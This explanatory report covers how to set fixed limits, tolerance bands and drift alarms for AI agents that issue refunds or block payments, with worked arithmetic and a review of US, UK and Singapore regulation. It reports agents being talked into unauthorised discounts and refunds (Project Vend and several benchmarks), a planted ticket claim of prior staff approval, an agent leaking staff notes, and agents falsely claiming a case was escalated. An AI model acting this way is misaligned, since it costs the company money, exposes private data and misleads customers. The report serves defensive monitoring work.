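# Setting monitoring thresholds and drift alarms for AI agents that approve refunds and flag fraud

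## What these agents decide and what monitoring has to catch

Retailers, banks and payment companies have begun to let AI agents make small decisions about money, such as whether a customer gets a refund, a payment goes through or an account looks stolen. An agent here is a language model connected to software tools that let it look up records and act on what it finds. People write the agent's rules and read its reports, but usually nobody checks a decision before the money moves.

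Monitoring has to make up for that missing check with three controls. A fixed limit caps the size, number or total value of the agent's actions, and software outside the agent enforces it. A tolerance band is the range within which a monitored measure may vary before someone must look (amber) or act (red). A drift alarm signals when the data or the agent's behaviour has departed from a reference period, the baseline. How to set these controls depends on what the agents do and how they go wrong.

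### How a refund agent works

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where an agent handles customers' free-text messages by following a written procedure. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy for that item and checks whether the order is eligible for a refund. It then refunds exactly the authorised amount, or passes the case to a person if the order does not qualify, and writes a reply containing only claims that the records support. Only one of the agent's seven tools moves money, and it issues the refund whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as Mohammadi notes a real payments interface would.

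Some agents also check a customer profile. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test shop where the agent must send customers to a supervisor, rather than refund them directly, if their profile has a critical risk level, a flag or worrying staff notes. In one run, the agent sent a customer to a supervisor and then told the customer what was in the staff notes about past refunds.

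The hardest errors to monitor don't show up in the conversation. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs and had a language model judge the runs. When the fault didn't change the reply, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the original correct ones. The same model caught all 200 of these faults when it saw every step and was told to check each one. A monitor therefore needs the log of tool calls as well as the transcript.

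Other errors move no money at first. In one refund task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands far more than the agent may offer. The agent errs if it promises the sum or claims that the request has gone to Finance when nobody has sent it. Promises can still cost a company money. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, discuss a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot.

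Customers often complain within days when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. They have no reason to report a refund it wrongly approves, so the company finds those mistakes only through an audit, if at all.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such an agent. In November 2025, *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (AWS, 2025) described agents that pulled order histories and calculated refunds while guiding a human representative. A year later the product could act alone. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the new version verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates the return address and issues the refund. It calls in a person only when the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment.

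### How a fraud agent works

A fraud agent works faster and with fewer tools than a refund agent. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes one developed at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. An ordinary scoring model and a set of rules screen every payment, and only the risky or ambiguous ones go to the agent. The agent reads the payment, up to 15 of the user's recent transactions, and a summary of how quickly and how often that user has been paying. It then assigns a risk level from 1 to 5. By default a 4 or 5 blocks the payment, but a short list of rules can turn a 3 into a block or a 4 into an approval. Each week a second agent proposes changes to those rules, and a fixed program accepts only the changes that confirmed outcomes support. With the best-performing model, the whole decision took about 1.5 seconds on average, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for a conventional model.

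If the system cannot parse the agent's answer, it lets the payment through. Garbled output can therefore lower the block rate without anyone noticing, but cannot raise it.

When the agent misses a fraud, the account holder may spot it on a statement and dispute it, and only then does the company get the label, meaning the true outcome of the case. Tan and colleagues assumed a delay of two weekly cycles. Wrong blocks are harder to learn from. The honest customer knows at once, but the company sees only a stopped payment, which can no longer prove to have been good. (Tan and colleagues tested the system by replaying nine weeks of real payments, so their results leave out how customers or thieves would have reacted to its blocks.)

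Most published designs confine the language model in a similar way. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) grouped 19 papers on fraud and content moderation by design pattern. In ten of the papers the model was a classifier or a tightly constrained scorer, and in three it carried out a multi-step investigation. Live use in banking was still rare in the spring of 2026. That March, Mila, the Quebec AI institute, held a roundtable with about 30 professionals from some 15 Canadian financial institutions and found that most of the organisations were testing agents rather than deploying them.

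### What a language model changes

A conventional fraud-scoring model turns a fixed list of numbers and categories into a score. The same input gives the same score, and staff choose the score above which the company blocks a payment. Agents differ from these models in several ways.

These agents take in free text, so anyone who can write to them can try to persuade them. In one task in the enterprise benchmark, the trap is a support ticket comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. The agent's rules are often free text as well. The instructions in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) allow a refund if the service was "not delivered as promised" or if the problem was severe enough. They set no numerical threshold, so operators have to infer how strict the agent is from its decisions.

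The agents' output also varies. Participants at Mila's roundtable pointed out that a different answer is not always a bug, so monitoring has to separate harmless variation from real change. Large changes sometimes have unexpected causes. Mohammadi reran a judge that was given only replies, keeping the same model and prompt but using a newer version of the software that runs the model, and its flags on the same 100 correct runs fell from 33 to 23. Tan and colleagues gave one fraud agent, built on GPT-5.4, a weekly free-text memory of past mistakes. It blocked 41% of the payments in the sample, while a version without that memory blocked under 9%.

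Finally, an agent's tool call can pay a customer directly, so a bad decision does harm without another system having to use it, as it would a bad score. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the usual controls in finance, including those based on regulators' model guidance, assume that a system behaves consistently between validations. An agent whose model, instructions or memory can change in the meantime does not meet that assumption.

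### Two running examples

Two invented agents will supply the worked numbers from here on.

The refund agent receives 2,000 requests a day and approves 70% of them, at an average of $40 each. That makes 1,400 refunds and $56,000 a day. Two percent of these approvals are wrong, which comes to 28 refunds and $1,120 a day.

The fraud agent sees 100,000 payments a day. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly fraudulent, is 0.2%, or 200 payments. Its recall, the share of fraudulent payments that it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest payments that it flags, is 1%. An ordinary day then looks like this:

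| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,158 | 98,842 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, is 160 out of 1,158, or about 14%. The agent wrongly flags only one honest payment in a hundred, but honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 499 to 1, so about six in seven flags fall on honest customers.

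The same arithmetic makes small tests misleading. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but that result is still compatible with an actual false-positive rate as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real cases were faulty, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

### What each control catches

If the refund agent starts approving 28 requests a day that it should refuse, on top of the 28 it already gets wrong, the daily loss doubles to $2,240.

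Fixed limits of $100 a refund and $70,000 a day would not catch the extra refunds, which average $40 like the rest and raise the day's total only to $57,120. The limits do stop a $40 refund that goes out as $4,000, or a loop that pays the same customer all night. They work immediately, need no statistics, and hold even if someone has persuaded the agent to approve a bad refund. But as Aldridge and Krawciw put it, such rules constrain what a system may do and cannot show whether the way it decides has drifted.

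A tolerance band on the number of approvals does better. If requests are independent, the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 20, so a band of two standard deviations runs from 1,359 to 1,441. The new average of 1,428 is inside the band, but on about one day in four the count will exceed the upper limit by chance and someone will look. A band is good at catching a large, sudden change, such as an approval rate of 85% on the morning after a software update.

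A drift alarm can detect small, persistent changes because it adds up evidence over many days. Three weeks of daily counts around 1,428 are good evidence of a change, even though a single such count is weak evidence. The alarm can't detect the 28 wrong refunds a day that were there from the start, because they are part of the baseline. The count of approvals also won't change if the agent starts to refuse one good request for each bad one it approves. Only checking individual decisions against the truth will find these errors.

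### False alarms and late detection

If a measure is noisy, a threshold close to normal behaviour produces false alarms, which staff learn to ignore, while a threshold far from it detects real trouble late. Two averages describe this trade-off. The false-alarm interval is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm.

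For the refund agent, the band from 1,359 to 1,441 gives a false alarm about every 23 days and catches the 28 extra refunds after about 4 days, by which time they have cost about $4,500. Widening the band to three standard deviations, from 1,339 to 1,461, reduces false alarms to about one a year, but the delay grows to roughly 20 days and the cost of the extra refunds to about $23,000. Which band is better depends on what an investigation costs.

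This tradeoff is separate from the fraud agent's own, in which a stricter agent misses less fraud but blocks more honest customers. Participants at Mila's roundtable considered a jump in false positives from 10% to 35% unsustainable because it overwhelms the analysts. Aldridge and Krawciw also see a legal risk, because a model tuned to reduce missed fraud, with no reviewed limit on wrongful declines, can learn to decline some groups of customers far more than others.

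### When the cases themselves change

The calculations above assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. Refund requests and payments are seldom stationary, and three kinds of change need different responses. In the descriptions that follow, *x* is what the agent can observe about a case and *y* is the case's true outcome.

In an input shift, the mix of cases *p(x)* changes while the link *p(y | x)* stays the same. For example, a retailer launches a line of shoes and gets more refund requests for wrong sizes, each as deserving as before. The approval rate climbs to 75% even though the agent is working correctly. Similarly, when a shop starts selling abroad, payments with foreign cards become common, each as risky as before. The fraud agent flags more payments, and total fraud may also rise, because the mix is riskier.

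In a base-rate shift, fraud or abuse becomes more or less common, which changes *p(y)*, but fraudulent and honest cases each look the same as before, so *p(x | y)* stays constant. For example, more customers may make the familiar false claim that a parcel never arrived. Or a gang may buy a batch of stolen cards, raising the number of frauds from 200 to 400 a day without changing what they look like. The fraud agent's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, so it catches 320 and misses 80. Missed fraud has doubled, but flags have risen only from 1,158 to 1,316, and precision has improved to 24%, so a dashboard that showed only precision would make the change look like an improvement.

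Concept drift is a change in the link itself, so that the same features now imply a different outcome. A photograph of a smashed vase used to be fair evidence of a smashed vase; once abusers can generate such pictures, the same request deserves less trust. (Strictly, a base-rate shift alters *p(y | x)* as well. By Bayes' rule, doubling the overall odds of fraud doubles the odds for every payment. But it leaves the ranking of payments by risk as it was, and concept drift can overturn that ranking.)

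Real attacks mix these kinds. In Tan and colleagues' data, confirmed frauds averaged about 72 a week except in one week, when they reached 235. A coordinated attack using small payments accounted for 206 of those. Fraud had become more common and taken a new form, and the conventional models missed much of it because even the most recent version had been retrained before the pattern appeared. The agent, which compared each payment with the user's recent history, caught far more of the attack, with recall 38 percentage points higher than that of the conventional model without retraining. The labels that would have confirmed the attack were not due until after the nine weeks had ended.

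## What bank model-risk guidance asks for

Banks relied on automated decisions long before language models, and their supervisors have developed a discipline for controlling those decisions, called model-risk management. It involves testing the models a bank uses, monitoring their performance, and limiting the damage when they are wrong or staff misuse them. It covers who may set a threshold, how closely staff should monitor it and what they should do after a breach, but the bank chooses the threshold's value.

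Model-risk management in the United States was based for 15 years on SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same guidance in 2017. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had trusted risk models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress, and nobody independent had challenged them hard enough.

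On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the earlier guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which the Federal Reserve lists as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. Four of its practices are relevant to thresholds.

### Materiality, challenge, monitoring and outcomes

Banks rank their models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the affected portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk generally ranks higher. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models need more rigorous oversight. The agencies don't prescribe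 a set of tiers, so each bank defines its own.

Materiality affects a threshold because it determines how much a late alarm costs. In the refund example, narrowing the band from three standard deviations to two adds about 15 false alarms a year and saves about $18,500 each time wrong refunds double. If they double once a year, the narrower band pays for itself as long as each investigation costs less than about $1,250. If the average refund were $400 rather than $40, that limit would be about $12,500.

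Independent challenge, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call "effective challenge", means that objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on their findings. The agencies also warn that the people who build models and the people who validate them can have conflicting incentives. The same conflict arises when a team sets its own alarms. If its bonus depends on how many refunds it automates, it has a reason to prefer a wide alarm band, so someone outside the team should be able to question the width and have the band narrowed. This need not require a separate department, since the agencies consider the rigour of a review more important than the bank's organisational structure.

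Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, activities, data or market conditions change. The agencies name no statistic for detecting such changes. How often a bank reports on a model, and in how much detail, depends on the kind of model, its materiality and the availability of new data. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank can restrict what the model does or monitor it more closely.

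In outcomes analysis, the bank compares a model's output with what happened. Suppose a conventional fraud model gives every payment a probability of fraud, and over 30 days those probabilities add up to 6,000 expected frauds, but the bank later confirms 6,900. If frauds were independent, chance would seldom move the count by more than about 150, so the model is underestimating fraud. Under SR 26-2, a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model when its errors persist outside the performance thresholds the bank has set. This 15% gap would prompt an investigation at a bank with a 10% threshold but not at one with a 20% threshold, and both responses would be consistent with the guidance.

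### What the guidance covers

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition also leaves out rule-based software that doesn't use such theories. For a large bank running systems like the two examples, the result would be as follows.

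| Component | Covered by SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional fraud score | Yes | Statistical method that produces an estimate |
| Language-model agent that blocks payments | No | Generative and agentic AI excluded |
| Language-model refund agent | No | Generative and agentic AI excluded |
| Fixed limit of $100 a refund | No | Simple rule, not a model |

The guidance can cover only part of a system. In a bank that copied Coinbase's design, it would apply to the conventional score that screens payments but not to the agent that acts on that score. If the score starts passing fewer payments to the agent, the agent will block fewer even though it has not changed, and someone who monitors only one of the two could easily misread the cause. The agencies ask banks to consider how models interact, and expect them to use their general risk management to determine controls for tools the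 guidance leaves out.

The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks whose models are unusually numerous and complex, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking.

Nothing in the guidance is compulsory, even for a large bank with a conventional model. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model-risk management. That reservation may matter. American Banker's essay notes that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label as guidance, and predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor their agents. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported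 in June that regulators had already begun to raise AI in routine examinations.

This guidance does not apply to retailers. Bank supervisors do not examine a retailer's refund agent, whatever its size, so materiality rankings and independent challenge are voluntary for the retailer. If a bank used the same software to refund card fees, its examiners could ask about it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

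The agencies excluded AI agents from their April guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, says the agencies planned to issue a public request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December.

Instead, on 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners as Bulletin 2026-54. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", which an executive order had made the federal government's word for AI. The term covers ordinary fraud scores as well as language models and does not imply superhuman ability. However, the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the others. Its list of uses includes fraud detection, payments and customer service.

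The framework also treats risk differently from SR 26-2, under which a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and a simple rule is not a model. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency it has and how much human oversight remains, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By this reasoning, the refund agent's power to pay customers and whether those payments can be recovered matter more than the size of its language model.

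The passage on thresholds is short. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that banks may calibrate metrics, thresholds and escalation to a system's potential consequences, its autonomy, its expected variability and its rate of change. Each of these affects the refund agent's alarms:

- Higher consequences, such as larger refunds, justify a narrower band.
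- Autonomy makes delay expensive, because nobody stops a bad refund between the decision and the payment.
- Variability calls for a wider band. If weekends and promotions raised the standard deviation of daily approvals from about 20 to 40, the band from 1,359 to 1,441 would give a false alarm about every three days instead of every 23.
- Rapid change makes a baseline go out of date, so an agent whose supplier updates its model every month needs more frequent checks than one that stays the same for a year.

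These considerations can conflict when an agent pays large sums, which calls for a narrow band, but behaves erratically, which calls for a wide one. The summary gives no formula for weighing them. A bank in that position may do better to reduce the possible loss with a fixed limit than to look for an ideal band.

Morrison Foerster also report that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Averages can miss such events. The test shop's agent revealed staff notes to a customer. If the refund agent did the same in one conversation out of 10,000, it would happen about every five days. This wouldn't change the approval count, the average refund or the daily total, so only checking individual conversations for disclosures would find it.

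The framework uses the word "may" throughout, and the OCC says that it sets no expectations for banks. Its practical value to a bank is that it shows what an examiner could ask. Other US authorities have taken different approaches. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance.

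### Britain and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines models more broadly. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, published in 2023 and in effect since May 2024, is aimed at banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using internal models. It counts a quantitative method as a model even if the output is qualitative, and it does not exclude generative AI. A fraud agent that writes "high risk" instead of a number could therefore be a model under SS1/23 but fall outside the US guidance. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. Banks sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity and test performance against thresholds they choose themselves.

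Singapore's guidance is broader in scope. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies. The guidelines therefore cover a language-model refund agent at a Singaporean bank, even if the bank bought it from a vendor. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that institutions are accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them.

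The requirements on oversight and risk systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, where monitoring would normally belong, take effect in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS also intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful (Benicia Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). For now, it expects each institution to apply the guidelines in proportion to its own risks. The main expectations that Xinhua lists include no numerical threshold.

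### Whether regulators should supply numbers

None of these countries sets a limit on how far approvals may rise before someone must investigate. The $30 billion figure in SR 26-2 refers to the bank's size, and the published summaries of the OCC and MAS texts describe how to think about thresholds without giving any. The Basel rules do set numerical zones for backtesting banks' trading models, so supervisors are not opposed to numbers in principle.

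One reason to leave out specific thresholds is that the same threshold works differently at different volumes. Suppose a regulator required every company to investigate whenever daily approvals moved more than 3% from normal. With 2,000 requests a day, the refund agent would trigger a false alarm about every 26 days, and a 2% rise in approvals would be caught after about 4 days. A company with 200 requests a day would get a false alarm every other day, because small counts vary more in proportion. A company with 20,000 would almost never get a false alarm, but it would take more than two months to notice the same 2% rise, while losing ten times as much money each day as the company with 2,000.

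Bank trade groups have also favoured flexibility because it leaves room for innovation. In a submission to the White House science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked for a "risk-based and innovation-centric" approach to model risk, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation. Regulators have also signalled that AI is advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must still address the risks.

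American Banker's essay agrees that rules written for statistical models did not suit language models and were slowing careful deployment, but it criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework for agents without replacing it. The OCC's November framework only partly addresses this criticism, because it guides examiners and places no requirements on banks. A bank that chooses its own threshold can choose one that almost never triggers an alarm, and an independent reviewer who objects has no outside standard to cite. Banks also seldom publish their thresholds, so the reviewer usually can't compare the bank's threshold with those of other banks.

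The arithmetic rules out a uniform threshold, but regulators could still require each bank to state how its own threshold performs. An examiner could ask for the average time between false alarms, the delay in detecting a change the bank considers serious, and the expected loss before the alarm.

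## Fixed limits on what an agent can pay or block

Fixed limits cap how much the agent can pay out before an alarm goes off, which partly determines the size of the loss. Most companies need several limits, because a cap on the size of each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds.

### The kinds of limit

The simplest limit applies to each action, such as a cap of $100 per refund, but an agent could still pay $99 when the customer was owed $40. Code can be stricter by comparing the refund with the order. At Mohammadi's simulated support desk, for instance, a program could check before paying that the refund equals the authorised amount, that the log contains an eligibility check, and that the company hasn't already refunded the order.

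A limit per customer caps repeated refunds to the same person. If the refund agent can pay one customer at most $200 in any 30 days, a loop that keeps sending someone $100 can make only two payments in that period. The code should identify customers by something that is hard to replace, such as a payment card, because anyone can get a new email address for free.

Limits on total refunds cover errors spread over many customers. With only a daily limit, an agent stuck in a fast loop could pay out the whole day's allowance in minutes. The refund agent pays out about $2,300 in an average hour, so an hourly limit of $7,000 leaves room for the busiest hours. With that limit, a runaway agent would need almost 11 hours to pay out $75,000, and staff could get a warning the first time it reached the limit.

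Some payments an agent may offer, such as discounts, store credit or a goodwill payment for a late parcel, have no authorised amount to match, so each type needs its own limit. The company also needs a combined limit across all types, because otherwise an agent that has reached its discount limit can hand out store credit instead.

The fraud agent needs a limit on how many honest customers it blocks. Nobody knows on the day which blocked payments were honest, so the limit has to apply to all blocks. The agent normally blocks 1,158 payments a day. Suppose the limit is 1,500 and a faulty update triples the false-positive rate to 3%. The agent reaches the limit before midday, having blocked about 1,420 honest customers instead of the 2,990 it would have blocked by midnight. If the code then lets every payment through, about 84 frauds that the agent would have caught succeed during the rest of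 the day.

The same limit does more damage during an attack. If fraud rose tenfold to 2,000 cases a day, an agent working correctly would reach 1,500 blocks early in the afternoon, and about 670 frauds that it would have stopped would then go through. The number of blocks doesn't distinguish a faulty agent from a wave of fraud, so it is safer for the code to change the response at the limit, for example by asking customers to confirm a payment with a one-time code, than to stop intervening.

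### Why ordinary code has to enforce them

An agent may exceed a limit that appears only in its instructions, such as "never refund more than $100", because the model reads the instruction along with everything the customer writes and may give the customer's words more weight. To enforce a limit, the company gives the agent no direct access to the payment system. The agent sends its request to a small conventional program whose rules the conversation cannot change. The program checks the limits and the running totals, then pays or rejects the refund.

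The best-known demonstration that agents give in to customers is *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with staff as customers. In the first phase, Anthropic reported, staff talked the agent into numerous discount codes and got some items free, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the discounts, the agent announced a plan to end them but was offering them again within days.

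The second phase used newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", which set targets and ruled on the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. However, the CEO approved about eight lenient requests for every one it denied. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from the sale. Several things changed at once and the shop was expanding, so these figures don't isolate the CEO's effect, but they suggest that a second language model is a poor substitute for a fixed limit. Anthropic observed that the CEO shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. The shopkeeper had no access to a payment interface for buying stock, so it always had to go through a person.

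The shop became profitable in most weeks, but staff still found ways to trick the agent. Reporters did too when Anthropic installed it in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

Benchmarks allow a more systematic comparison, though their customers are simulated and no money is paid. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages from customers seeking concessions that company policy did not allow, across ten kinds of customer service. Five models each replied once, and two language models scored the replies. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, and DeepSeek v3.2 was the most likely to give in. Companies have since replaced most of these models. Because the models replied only once and had no tools, the results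 show what an agent would promise, not what it would pay.

An agent can overpay even when the customer is honest. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* tested seven models on 2,500 complaints in which the customer revealed the facts gradually. In 92% of the conversations examined, Qwen3-32B made a goodwill offer in its first reply, when the customer had disclosed less than a fifth of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 31%. These early offers committed money before the agents knew what had gone wrong, though they were not necessarily too high, since agents that knew the whole story from the start offered somewhat more. Aggressive customers, however, could push agents into giving too much.

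In the same experiments, written guidance did little to control spending. Four of the models handled complaints better when given a written procedure, but their average goodwill offer fell only slightly for two and rose for the other two, nearly doubling for Llama 3.3 70B. Training had a larger effect. After a small model was trained on well-handled complaints, its average offer fell by almost half and more customers accepted the outcome. Even then, the average does not show the largest payment the model might make.

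The agent's tone can also affect its decisions. In *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of retail requests that the written policy does not clearly settle, agents with a "very helpful" persona denied requests significantly less often than agents with a "direct" one. A company that rewrites its agent's instructions to sound friendlier could therefore pay more in refunds even if its refund policy stays the same.

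No company appears to have published what its refund agent's mistakes cost in 2026, so the size of real losses is unknown. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported in July that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay when chatbots invented answers that sounded like policy. A payment limit gives little protection against such losses, because the company may owe the money once the agent has promised it. The program that enforces the limits would also have to check outgoing messages for offers, or let the agent state only amounts the program has already approved.

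### Deriving a limit from a loss budget

A company can choose a daily limit by deciding how much it is prepared to lose in one failure:

worst loss = excess money out per day × (days to detect + days to stop)

The refund agent normally pays out $56,000 a day, so a daily limit of $75,000 leaves room for up to $19,000 a day in mistaken refunds. If staff review the totals once a week, they may take seven days to notice the problem and another two to find the cause and stop it. The worst loss is then $19,000 × 9, or $171,000.

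The same formula can give the limit for a chosen maximum loss. A company that will accept a loss of only $100,000 can lose about $11,100 a day over nine days, which means a limit of about $67,000. Or it can keep the $75,000 limit and ensure that it detects and stops a failure within five days, for a worst loss of $95,000. Detection time depends on what the company measures. A band on the number of approvals would show the extra $19,000 the next morning if it went out as 475 more refunds of $40, but not if the number of refunds stayed the same and the average rose from $40 to $54.

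The calculation assumes that the usual $56,000 still goes to customers who deserve it. If the agent refused them and paid the wrong people instead, the loss could in principle reach the full $75,000 a day, or $675,000 over nine days. The room under the limit also grows on quiet days, from the usual $19,000 to $35,000 on a Sunday with $40,000 of legitimate refunds.

A lower limit reduces the largest possible loss but interferes with legitimate refunds on busy days. Suppose the agent receives 3,000 requests instead of 2,000 on 20 days a year, after sales and holidays. At the usual approval rate and average amount, it should pay out $84,000 on each of those days. A person reviews any refund above the limit, at $5 per review.

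| Daily limit | Worst loss over nine days | Refunds held on a busy day | Cost of reviews per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | $171,000 | 225 | $22,500 |
| $70,000 | $126,000 | 350 | $35,000 |
| $65,000 | $81,000 | 475 | $47,500 |
| $60,000 | $36,000 | 600 | $60,000 |

Each $5,000 reduction in the limit costs another $12,500 a year and takes $45,000 off the worst loss. It pays for itself if failures that use the full limit happen more often than about once every three and a half years. Smaller failures never reach the limit, so they don't help justify a tighter one. The table leaves out the annoyance to customers whose refunds are held, 98% of whom deserve them.

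A limit below $60,000 starts to affect normal days. If individual refunds have a standard deviation of $30, the daily total varies by about $1,400 by chance alone, and a limit of $57,000 would block legitimate refunds on about one normal day in four.

A company can avoid the trade-off by raising the limit in advance for days it knows will be busy. It can also set the limit in proportion to demand, for example at $37.50 per request received, which comes to $75,000 on a normal day and $112,500 on a busy one. With a proportional limit, however, anyone who floods the agent with requests raises its limit.

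### Knight Capital and the market access rule

In the loss-budget formula, the days needed to stop a failure count as much as the days needed to detect it. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 largely because it could not stop a failure that its staff had already seen. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

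In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that used to turn it on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares, and it had never retested the rest.

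On 1 August, the first orders with the reused signal arrived. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

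Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but no software stopped the orders when the account passed it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they exceeded the limit within about a second. Senior staff saw them accumulating on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it ran late when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written procedure for such an emergency. While the system kept trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the same error on those servers.

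The SEC also found that some of Knight's position limits ignored orders that were still outstanding. A refund limit can have the same flaw. If 50 copies of the agent run at once and the code counts only completed refunds, each copy can pay out the same remaining $100. The code has to reserve the money before it sends the payment.

Knight had broken the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), which was already in force and applies to brokers with direct access to a market. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold fixed in advance. They must also reject orders that are too large or badly priced, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker must review the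 whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it.

A retailer with a refund agent has no such duty, but the rule is a good template. It covers single actions, customers, short periods and the firm as a whole, and it requires the software to reject an order before it reaches the market rather than report it afterwards. For a retailer, the requirement of exclusive control would mean that the company decides the limits, not the agent's supplier. The rule doesn't specify amounts. According to Mondaq, SEC staff said in 2014 that choosing a threshold requires "reasonable business judgment", so brokers have to make the same calculation as the refund company.

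### Limits that card networks impose

Visa and Mastercard set limits, expressed as ratios, for merchants that accept their cards. A merchant that exceeds these limits pays penalties rather than having its payments stopped.

For online and other remote payments, Visa (2025) adds the month's fraud reports to the month's disputes, in which a cardholder contests a charge, and divides the total by the number of settled payments. Visa classes a merchant in the United States, Canada, the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region as excessive if this ratio reaches 1.5%, down from 2.2% before 1 April 2026. The 1.5% threshold applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month.

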